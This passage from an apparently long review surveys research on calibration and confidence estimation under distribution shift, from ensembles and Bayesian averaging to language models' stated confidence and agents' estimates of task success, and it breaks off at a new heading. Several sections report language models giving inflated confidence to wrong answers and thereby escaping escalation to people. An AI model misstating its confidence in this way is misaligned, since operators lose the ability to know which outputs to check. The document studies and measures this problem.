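The text experiment measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. Only ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar topics than on the familiar ones. The two last-layer methods gave more confident wrong answers than plain softmax, especially on the unrelated sentences. These methods need little extra compute because they randomize only the final layer. They may have done poorly because the earlier layers can turn a strange input into features typical of a familiar class, so the final layer receives no sign that the input is unusual.

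Another test, on bacterial DNA, comes closest to the situation of an agent that asks for help below a confidence threshold. The network learned to recognize ten classes of bacteria with about 80% accuracy, then received a mixture that also contained 60 unknown classes. With the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right. An agent that escalated only below 0.9 would therefore have been wrong in more than a third of the cases it handled alone.

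Ensembles kept improving with up to 50 members, but five members gave most of the gain.

### Ensembles and larger models

Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether ensembles performed better only because they had more weights. They doubled the number of filters in their plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. Under medium and strong shifts, the larger networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals, so size alone did not seem to explain the ensembles' advantage.

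Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, examined the usual explanation, that the members disagree more on unfamiliar data. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as U = 1 − Σ p_k², which is 0 when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For an ensemble, U splits exactly into two parts:

ensemble uncertainty = diversity of the members + average uncertainty of a single member.

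Diversity is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. In the cat and dog example, each member is quite certain, so the members' average uncertainty is only 0.095. The diversity is 0.389, and the ensemble's uncertainty is the sum of the two, 0.484.

Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. As in earlier work, ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images overall, but this was because each member was less certain about those images. When the comparison was limited to familiar and shifted images on which single members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same. The differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore gave little warning of shift beyond the members' own uncertainty.

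If individual networks are confident on a strange image, an ensemble of them will therefore probably not be much less confident. Confident members can still split three to two, as in the example, but these results suggest that such splits are no more common for strange images than for familiar ones. The shifted test sets contained the same classes as the training data, so the experiments do not cover inputs such as letters shown to a digit classifier.

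The researchers also compared an ensemble of four small networks with a single wider network that reached nearly the same Brier score. Both improved predictions on largely the same images. Across many more models, performance on familiar data predicted performance under shift, and the relationship was the same for ensembles and single networks.

This conflicts less with the 2019 result than it seems, because Ovadia and colleagues' wider networks were no more accurate than their smaller ones under medium and strong shift, whereas Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched the ensemble. An ensemble is still a convenient way to get a better model, and Abe and colleagues confirm that it improves on its members. But an operator who can run a larger, more accurate network shouldn't expect an ensemble of smaller ones to provide extra protection against unfamiliar inputs.

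### When better Bayesian averaging does worse

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that a close approximation to the Bayesian average gave worse results under shift than ordinary training, which looks for the single most probable set of weights. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approximates the posterior accurately but takes several hours on eight specialized processors even for small networks.

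On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, an accurately sampled Bayesian network was more than five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network. But on heavily pixelated versions, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. On MNIST digits with added fog or changed brightness, one Bayesian network was no more accurate than random guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

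The corner pixels of MNIST images help explain this. Their value is always zero (black), so the first-layer weights that multiply them have no effect on any training prediction. The data therefore contain no information about those weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each sampled network has random values for them, which does no harm as long as the corners stay black. If noise turns a corner pixel gray, each first-layer unit multiplies a nonzero number by a random weight and passes the result to the next layer.

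Averaging over many samples does not remove the disturbance. Positive and negative random weights would cancel out in a linear model, but a ReLU blocks the negative values. Ordinary training avoids the problem because its penalty on large weights drives unused ones to zero, including those on the corners, so whatever appears there does not affect the output.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the input features is constant throughout the training data. The prediction for any new input that breaks this relation then depends on weights that the data never constrained. They expected noise to break such relations more often than rotation or scaling, and the Bayesian networks were most vulnerable to noise.

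Deep ensembles, SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and the usual form of variational inference do better under shift. Much of the improvement in the first three comes from their link to ordinary training. An ensemble averages ordinarily trained networks, SWAG collects weights along an ordinary training path, and dropout modifies ordinary training. Part of their robustness therefore comes from not following the posterior closely in directions that the data do not constrain.

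To fix this, the researchers proposed a prior that allows little variation in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. With it, Bayesian networks became competitive with ensembles in many tests, but they still did worse than a single ordinary network on images with altered contrast.

These experiments measured accuracy. An agent could cope with lower accuracy if its confidence fell by the same amount, because it would escalate more, but whether confidence does fall that way would need a separate test. The results do undermine the assumption that a Bayesian average automatically represents ignorance in a useful way. The network's behavior in directions its training data never covered depends on the prior, and with a prior chosen for convenience, otherwise harmless noise can cause wrong answers.

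### Newer image models

The networks in the 2019 benchmark were mostly from an older generation. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and related test sets. The best calibrated were mostly Vision Transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images, and MLP-Mixers, a simpler design. Neither relies on convolution, which earlier networks used to scan images with small filters.

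Calibration still worsened with distortion, but more slowly for these two families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images and better calibrated under strong distortion, especially after temperature scaling. More training data did not consistently improve or worsen calibration. One convolutional model had an ECE of about 0.018 after temperature scaling, whether it was trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

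Across these families, the models that were best calibrated on ImageNet were also best calibrated on shifted images, including drawings, sculptures and photographs that an older network had misclassified. Ovadia and colleagues had found earlier that good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over, but they compared ways of adjusting or averaging the same architecture, while Minderer and colleagues compared architectures. Temperature scaling, for example, can improve calibration on familiar data without changing anything the network has learned.

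Minderer and colleagues also asked which of two models a practitioner should choose if abstaining carries a fixed penalty. One was more accurate and the other was better calibrated by 0.009 in ECE. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%. This comparison fixes the share of cases on which the model abstains, so uniformly inflated scores don't affect the result. They would, however, make an agent with a fixed threshold escalate fewer cases.

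Some newer image models are underconfident instead of overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three of them, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older models. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (0.094 against 0.038).

The newer models' calibration improved under shift. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set that imitates the original, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Distortion lowered accuracy relative to confidence in all the models, which offset part of the newer models' initial underconfidence. Their low ECE under shift therefore comes partly from two errors that happen to offset each other, and it does not show that the scores respond correctly to difficult images.

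Recalibration removes one of the two errors. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.70 to cases it gets right 80% of the time, and temperature scaling raises the score to 0.80. If blur lowers the model's accuracy to 70% without changing its outputs, the original score would have matched its accuracy, but the recalibrated score is ten points too high.

Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary ImageNet images from 0.094 to 0.016. Recalibration also helped the newer models under mild distortion. For EVA, however, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest distortion intensity and by 0.034 at the highest, compared with leaving the scores alone. More elaborate recalibration methods also did worse than no recalibration at these intensities.

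The ranking of architectures did not carry over to medicine either. On four sets of medical images, including X-rays and ultrasound scans, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, among both old and new models. The sets ranged from about 800 images to more than 110,000, and most had a few classes of unequal size. So a hospital can't choose a model by how well calibrated it is on web photographs.

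### Fine-tuned language models

Language models also produce softmax scores, for instance over the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that these scores are often better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning than at the end. When they fine-tuned Meta's Llama3-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4% between an early step and a later one, while ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.063. A standard image network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds had its lowest ECE at about round 60.

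Ordinary training pushes the probability of the labeled answer towards 1 for every example, including ambiguous ones. Xie and colleagues' method, early-uncertainty-anchored calibration, keeps a frozen copy of the early model and adds two penalties to the training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × (distance from early predictions) + β × (distance from prototype predictions).

The first penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the early copy. The model therefore can't easily give an example a probability near 1 unless the early copy already did. The second penalty uses a prototype for each class, which is a weighted average of the early copy's internal representations of that class's examples. Examples that the early copy classified correctly with high probability get more weight. Each example's target probabilities depend on its similarity to every prototype,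 so an example halfway between two classes gets a target with spread-out probabilities. The recommended values for α and β are between 0.1 and 0.3.

To test the method under shift, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and then gave it three other sets. These included ARC-Challenge, which has harder questions from the same kind of exam, and CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations.

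| Test questions | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, anchored | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (same source) | 0.065 | 0.017 | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| SciQ | 0.067 | 0.025 | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.183 | 0.093 | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.254 | 0.125 | 72.1% | 73.1% |

Anchoring reduced the ECE by about half or more on every set, but lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by two points. The anchored model's ECE is still more than seven times as high on CommonsenseQA as on ARC-Easy. An operator who measured an ECE of 0.017 on ARC-Easy during testing would have no warning that the model's confidence and accuracy differ by an average of 12 points on everyday questions.

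Calibration hardly suffered on SciQ, although it is a different collection from ARC-Easy. Both sets were easy for the model, and its accuracy on them was almost the same. The large calibration errors appeared on the two sets where accuracy fell. Difficulty can also cause overconfidence without any shift. Ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge itself gave an ECE of 0.172 on those harder science questions, nearly as bad as after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy. The anchored model had an ECE of 0.036 when it trained on the same kind of question and 0.093 when it did not, so part of its advantage depends on familiar data.

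The method improved calibration on familiar images much more than it improved detection of unfamiliar ones. Xie and colleagues measured how well image networks' outputs separated images of the training classes from images in other collections. The AUROC rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points over ordinary training, for example from 88.4% to 89.3% when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set and Tiny-ImageNet the unfamiliar one. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the same kind of training cut the ECE from 0.034 to 0.005. Developers also build separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs.

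The language model comparison on unfamiliar question sets did not include temperature scaling or a deep ensemble. The anchored method needs only one run per answer, so it uses much less compute than an ensemble, but these results do not show which of the two would be better calibrated on new questions.

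## What language models say about their own confidence, and how it fares on unfamiliar questions

A softmax score over the letters A to D requires a multiple-choice question. Most requests to a language model aren't multiple-choice, and many commercial models don't expose their probabilities. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to estimate whether an answer is right, including asking the model how sure it is.

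Testing such a signal under shift takes planning, because a large language model learns from such varied text that an experimenter can rarely tell whether a question is unlike all of it. An experimenter can instead tune the signal on one kind of question and measure it on another. Far more often, researchers give a finished model hard questions and compare its confidence with its accuracy. Overconfidence in such a test is a problem for an operator, but difficulty can cause it without any shift, as Xie and colleagues' results on hard science questions showed.

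### Four signals

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a softmax probability for every possible next token. When the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence score. When the answer is free text, multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of that exact wording. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer but have the probability split between them.

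When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, its measured confidence depends on which possible outputs the analyst counts. Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 0.30, the other letters 0.10 together, and the remaining 0.60 to words such as "The" that could start a sentence. Its confidence in B is 0.30, or 0.75 if the analyst counts only the letters. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) computed both versions for five small models across 125 combinations of model, test and prompt. The expected calibration error (ECE) differed between the two by 0.149 on average. In one case, it was 0.891 by one definition and 0.066 by the other.

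Another way to measure confidence is to show the model the question and the proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of the token "true". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). Because only two replies are possible, probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same answer.

Agreement needs no access to probabilities. The operator puts the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the same answer comes back. Seven out of ten gives a score of 0.7. This measures how concentrated the model's answers are, so a common misconception that the model repeats every time gets a perfect 1.0. It also costs ten runs. (Agreement can help to recalibrate other scores too, as in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026).)

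Verbalized confidence is a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly high" that the model writes next to its answer. Getting it takes one run and works through any interface. But the model produces the number the same way as any other text, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compares several confidence signals from Google's small Gemma 3 4B model on the same 1,000 trivia questions. The model's written confidence percentages had an AUROC of 0.554, hardly better than chance, because nearly 98% of them were close to the maximum. The entropy of its first-token probabilities reached 0.701. A linear probe, a simple statistical model fitted to the network's internal activations, reached 0.837 at its best position. Cacioli also reports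 0.999 for ten repeated answers, but that score counts how many of the ten match the answer key, which an operator doesn't have.

### Self-assessment on new kinds of task

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic worked mainly with models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions with visible lettered options, the largest model's token probabilities were well calibrated. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely even after seeing examples of such questions.

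For open questions, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" used P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is true. Without examples in the prompt, these scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With 20 worked examples, they were reasonably well calibrated, and answers scoring above 50% were right much more often than the average answer. But the examples were drawn at random from the same test as the question. The result therefore applies to operators who already have some labeled cases of the same kind, which they usually don't have for unfamiliar questions.

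The researchers tested transfer with a different score, P(IK) (short for "I know"), which estimates the chance of a right answer from the question alone. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they put 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" into the training data. They then added an output for the score to the model and trained it on these labels. One version was trained only on trivia. Another was also trained on arithmetic, LAMBADA (which asks for the last word of a passage) and writing Python functions. Neither was trained on GSM8k, a set of mathematical word problems.

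| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, but its calibration did not carry over. Its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, the trivia version gave every question a low score, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 0.5.

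Most of these errors were underconfident, which would make an agent ask for help too often. On the word problems, however, the version with broader training was overconfident, though it had the better Brier score. An operator therefore couldn't assume that a score that was underconfident on one new task would also be underconfident on the next.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model write its P(IK) as a percentage, but stopped when early experiments showed no major gain on new tasks. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarizes two later studies of written confidence. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the written confidence of instruction-tuned models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that written confidence tended to be too high, possibly because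 models imitate the way people express certainty.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows requests. Kadavath and colleagues found that this training made token probabilities much too extreme, but that dividing the model's raw outputs by a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests.

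Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how much calibration worsened after instruction tuning in six newer open-weight models, using MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The base versions had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.040 and 0.103. The instruction-tuned versions, tested with the usual chat format, had an ECE between 0.109 and 0.421, although their accuracy was about five points higher on average. Gemma 3 4B had the largest increase in ECE, from 0.062 to 0.421.

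They then asked the models to rate each of the four options, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. All six models gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the signal. But three of every four answers in this test were wrong by design, so anything that lowered confidence in every answer would also have lowered the ECE. The benefit could be much smaller for the answers a model chooses itself, most of which are right.

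Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five small instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. The models' written confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities on the same questions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, written confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
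| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.192 | 0.608 |

On four easier tests, neither signal was consistently better. Written confidence therefore failed worst where the models were least accurate, which is the pattern an operator would fear under shift. However, this audit varied question difficulty and prompt wording, and did not tune scores on one kind of question and test them on another.

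Sometimes the models wrote no usable number. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence score for only 0.2% of the cases in a sentiment test, though most other wordings worked. An escalation rule therefore needs to specify what the agent does when there is no score.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between accuracy and the confidence scores that instruction-tuned models wrote for their long scientific answers. The scores clustered around a few values, most of them high.

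Larger commercial models do better, though not all of them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Sonnet, and Google's Gemini. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367.

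Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. Its Brier score was better than the 0.143 it would have received for stating 82.7% confidence every time, so its percentages did help to tell right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, answered 70.5% correctly and had a Brier score of 0.105, compared with 0.208 for stating 70.5% every time. The volunteer's percentages added more information than Gemini's, but one person is a very small sample.

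Fifty of the questions, such as one about the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, could be answered only by someone who had been there. The best models sensibly gave a confidence of around 25%. However, these questions are easy to recognize as unanswerable, while a case that a model gets wrong after a shift may look ordinary.

Newer models still have this problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, among others, on question answering by agents. In the "buried" condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, with an average of 98.4, and 81.4% of those answers were right. Four of the other five were wrong, so an agent that asked for help when its confidence was below 90 would have caught four of the 26 errors. Fable 5's scores were more spread out. It was close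 to calibrated in the "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in the "buried" one.

Open research problems are unfamiliar in a stronger sense, since no text contains their solutions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. For the 87 that were well posed and still open, its forecasts averaged 62%, but it solved nine (10%). When a solved problem was compared with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher forecast 71% of the time. Because the model chose the problems by its own forecasts, the list probably favors problems on which it overestimated its chances. The study also had no familiar problems for comparison, and it measured forecasts of solving a whole task, which differ from confidence in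 a finished answer.

Calibration also depends on how the operator asks for confidence. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, told models to list every possible answer with probabilities that add up to 1. For open questions, the list also included a "none of the above" entry for the remaining probability. Compared with asking for a single percentage, this lowered the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 0.263 to 0.136 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.277 to 0.100 on open ones. Accuracy hardly changed. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, still had an ECE of 0.202 on multiple-choice questions and 0.331 on open ones with the new prompt. These results again come from fixed sets of questions.

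### Accuracy and written confidence inside the network

Written percentages were much worse than token probabilities in several of these tests, which suggests that a network contains information about its accuracy that its written percentages leave out. Researchers have looked for that information in the activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer of the network passes on.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, first asked models only to answer questions. They ran each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right, then fitted a regression that predicts this accuracy from the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions correlated at 0.80 with the measured accuracy. In a separate prompt, they asked only for a confidence rating, and they fitted a second regression to predict that rating from the activations.

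Each regression gives a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so this is what one would expect if training had not tied the two together. The two readings could still correlate somewhat, because activations along different directions can rise and fall together.

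The relation between a model's confidence and its accuracy got worse when the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. Miao and Ungar measured the difference in average activations between high- and low-confidence cases, and between high- and low-accuracy cases. The similarity between these two differences was up to +0.26 when the model only gave a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. At that point, activations typical of high confidence resembled those typical of wrong answers.

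They also showed that the confidence direction affects what the model writes. On a set of math problems, Mistral-7B's average confidence was 64.7%. Adding the direction to its activations raised the average to 99.0%, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 23.1%. A direction computed from math problems also changed confidence on trivia and general knowledge, although in Qwen2.5-7B the effect was only about ten percentage points.

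Finally, they used the accuracy reading to decide how far to steer the written percentage, and report that this improved calibration four- to sevenfold. But the corrected percentage can only be as good as the accuracy reading, which comes from a regression fitted to particular questions. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that probes of this kind improved calibration on familiar material, but not consistently on unfamiliar code and factual questions.

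Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that raise written confidence in two three-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered a factual question and then rated their answer from 0 to 99. For each confident wrong answer, the researchers repeated the rating step with the correct answer in its place. They selected the cases in which the correct answer got a much lower rating and traced which components caused the difference.

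Removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections in the network eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components on one set of questions were also among the top ten on two other sets.

Replacing the output of the top ten components with a fixed average lowered Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.018 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. A milder intervention left an ECE of 0.063 but had a better Brier score, 0.146 against 0.161. Neither changed the accuracy, because the model had already answered. Since the full replacement had a lower calibration error but a worse Brier score, its confidence ratings must have had lower resolution, meaning that they separated right answers from wrong ones less well. An operator who wants to know which answers to escalate would therefore probably prefer the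 milder intervention.

The overlap between question sets shows that the same components inflate confidence on different material, but it would take a separate test to show that a correction of a given strength leaves the scores calibrated on new material.

### Training as a remedy

Training can reward a model for accurately stating its confidence as a percentage, and most studies of this approach test it on kinds of question the model wasn't trained on. They typically use the Brier score because it is a strictly proper scoring rule.

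Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied it to the probabilities that a model gives to each number it could write. If q_i is the probability of writing i%, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's loss is

Σ q_i × (y − i/100)², summed over i from 0 to 100.

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model has a 70% chance of writing "90%" and a 30% chance of writing "50%". The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642. If the model always wrote "10%", the loss would be 0.01.

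Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, then tested them on that dataset and four others. The table gives the ECE before and after training.

| Test questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (same source) | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.677 → 0.103 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.293 → 0.213 |
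| TriviaQA | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.372 → 0.174 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 0.147 → 0.139 | 0.220 → 0.182 | 0.281 → 0.182 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.377 → 0.196 | 0.479 → 0.348 | 0.575 → 0.272 |

Every figure improved, but Llama's near-perfect result on its training source carried over only to trivia. Its ECE was more than three times as high on word problems and nearly five times as high on questions about common misconceptions. Qwen improved less than Llama on every set except StrategyQA, and hardly at all on word problems.

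*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces complete answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. Its method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, uses the reward y − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's written confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. A wrong answer at 0.1 earns −0.01. The method improved calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar question sets. However, according to the paper, the error on unfamiliar sets is often still high in absolute terms, and a trained model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

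Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, extend this method by having the model write two percentages, one after reading the question and one after answering. For each question, the model makes several attempts in training. The target for the early percentage is the share of attempts that succeed. The target for the late one depends only on whether that particular attempt was right. If six of eight attempts are right, all eight have an early target of 0.75, while the late target is 1 for six of them and 0 for the other two. The total reward for an attempt is

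y + format + [1 − (early − share)²] + [1 − (late − y)²].

The format term is 1 if the reply is laid out correctly. Without the first term, a model could earn a high reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence. In a combined training run, the early percentage soon collapsed to a handful of values, so the researchers trained it alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in a model with 7 billion parameters, and for the first 100 steps in one with 30 billion.

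The researchers trained both models on 30,000 math problems with numerical answers. They tested the late percentages on 1,000 other math problems and on three unfamiliar sets: GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions that models often get wrong). The table compares CALIBER with the untrained models, training for right answers only, and the researchers' own version of calibration rewards.

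| ECE of the written percentage | Math | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.208 | 0.419 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| 7B, right answers only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, calibration rewards | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, before training | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| 30B, right answers only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
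| 30B, calibration rewards | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

The math column is somewhat flattering, because the researchers used the same 1,000 problems to decide which stage of each training run to keep.

Training on math for right answers alone made models' stated confidence less well calibrated on every other subject. Both calibration methods reversed this, and CALIBER's larger model was as well calibrated on GPQA as on math. Its ECE was more than four times as high on TriviaQA as on GPQA, though its accuracy was about the same (57% against 58%). Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain where calibration held up.

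Models with a low ECE did not always separate correct answers from wrong ones well. The smaller CALIBER model had an AUROC of only 0.585 on GPQA, and its Brier score of 0.246 was slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have had if it had given its average accuracy, 38%, as its confidence every time. Its scores were roughly right on average but gave little help in choosing which answers to send to a person. The larger model did better, with an AUROC of 0.731.

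Finlay and colleagues describe SimpleQA as a more extreme shift and advise readers to interpret it separately. Each method answered only about 5% of the questions correctly, and with so few correct answers, comparisons of AUROC are especially uncertain. The overconfidence is still clear, since the larger CALIBER model's written confidence averaged about 45% across more than 4,000 questions. SimpleQA differs from the training problems in both subject and difficulty, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

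The researchers also trained a version with the two targets swapped. In the smaller model, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER on math (0.024 against 0.028) but a much higher one on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296). A developer who compared the two on held-out math problems would have had no reason to expect the SimpleQA result and might have chosen the swapped version.

Cacioli's experiment on Gemma 3 4B shows how easily such training can fail. He registered the method and success criteria before collecting the evaluation data. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training on wrong answers, he planned to keep only the questions whose most frequent answer was right.

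The AUROC of the model's written confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 questions, most of which had a confidence target of 5%. Nearly all the remaining examples had high targets, so the model could do well in training by always writing a high number.

Cacioli then put the removed questions back, an exploratory change that he had not preregistered. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, while a control model trained on randomly shuffled targets stayed at chance. But the model now almost always gave its confidence as 5% or 95%. Its answers at 95% confidence were right 77% of the time, so an agent that acted on them would have been wrong on almost a quarter of them. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

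## Agents that estimate whether they will complete a task

Confidence on a trivia question concerns one answer. An agent that fixes a bug or rebooks a flight takes dozens of actions, and its operator wants to know whether the whole job will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the relevant estimate as

P(IS) = Pr(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | the information available so far).

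IS stands for "I succeed", by analogy with Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK). An estimate made before the work can determine whether the agent gets the task. One made during the work can make the agent stop and ask for help, and one made afterwards can determine whether a person checks the result.

### One number for a chain of actions

Well-calibrated confidence at each step is not enough to estimate whether an agent will complete a task. Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and the agent is right 90% of the time at each step. If its errors are independent, it completes 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of tasks. If they all fall in the same tenth of the tasks, it completes 90%. A confidence of 0.9 at every step is perfectly calibrated in both cases. In practice, as Lin and colleagues point out, errors are correlated because each step builds on the agent's own earlier output. Some of the uncertainty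 also comes from unreliable tools and a changing environment, which the model cannot measure by examining itself.

Chance also makes it harder for an agent to estimate whether it will complete a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents each task five times and found that they often succeeded in some runs and failed in others, even when random token selection was turned off where possible. If an agent completes a task 60% of the time, the best estimate it can make beforehand is 60%, which doesn't show which runs will fail. An estimate made after the work could in principle be much better, because the agent can inspect the result.

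### Before and after the work

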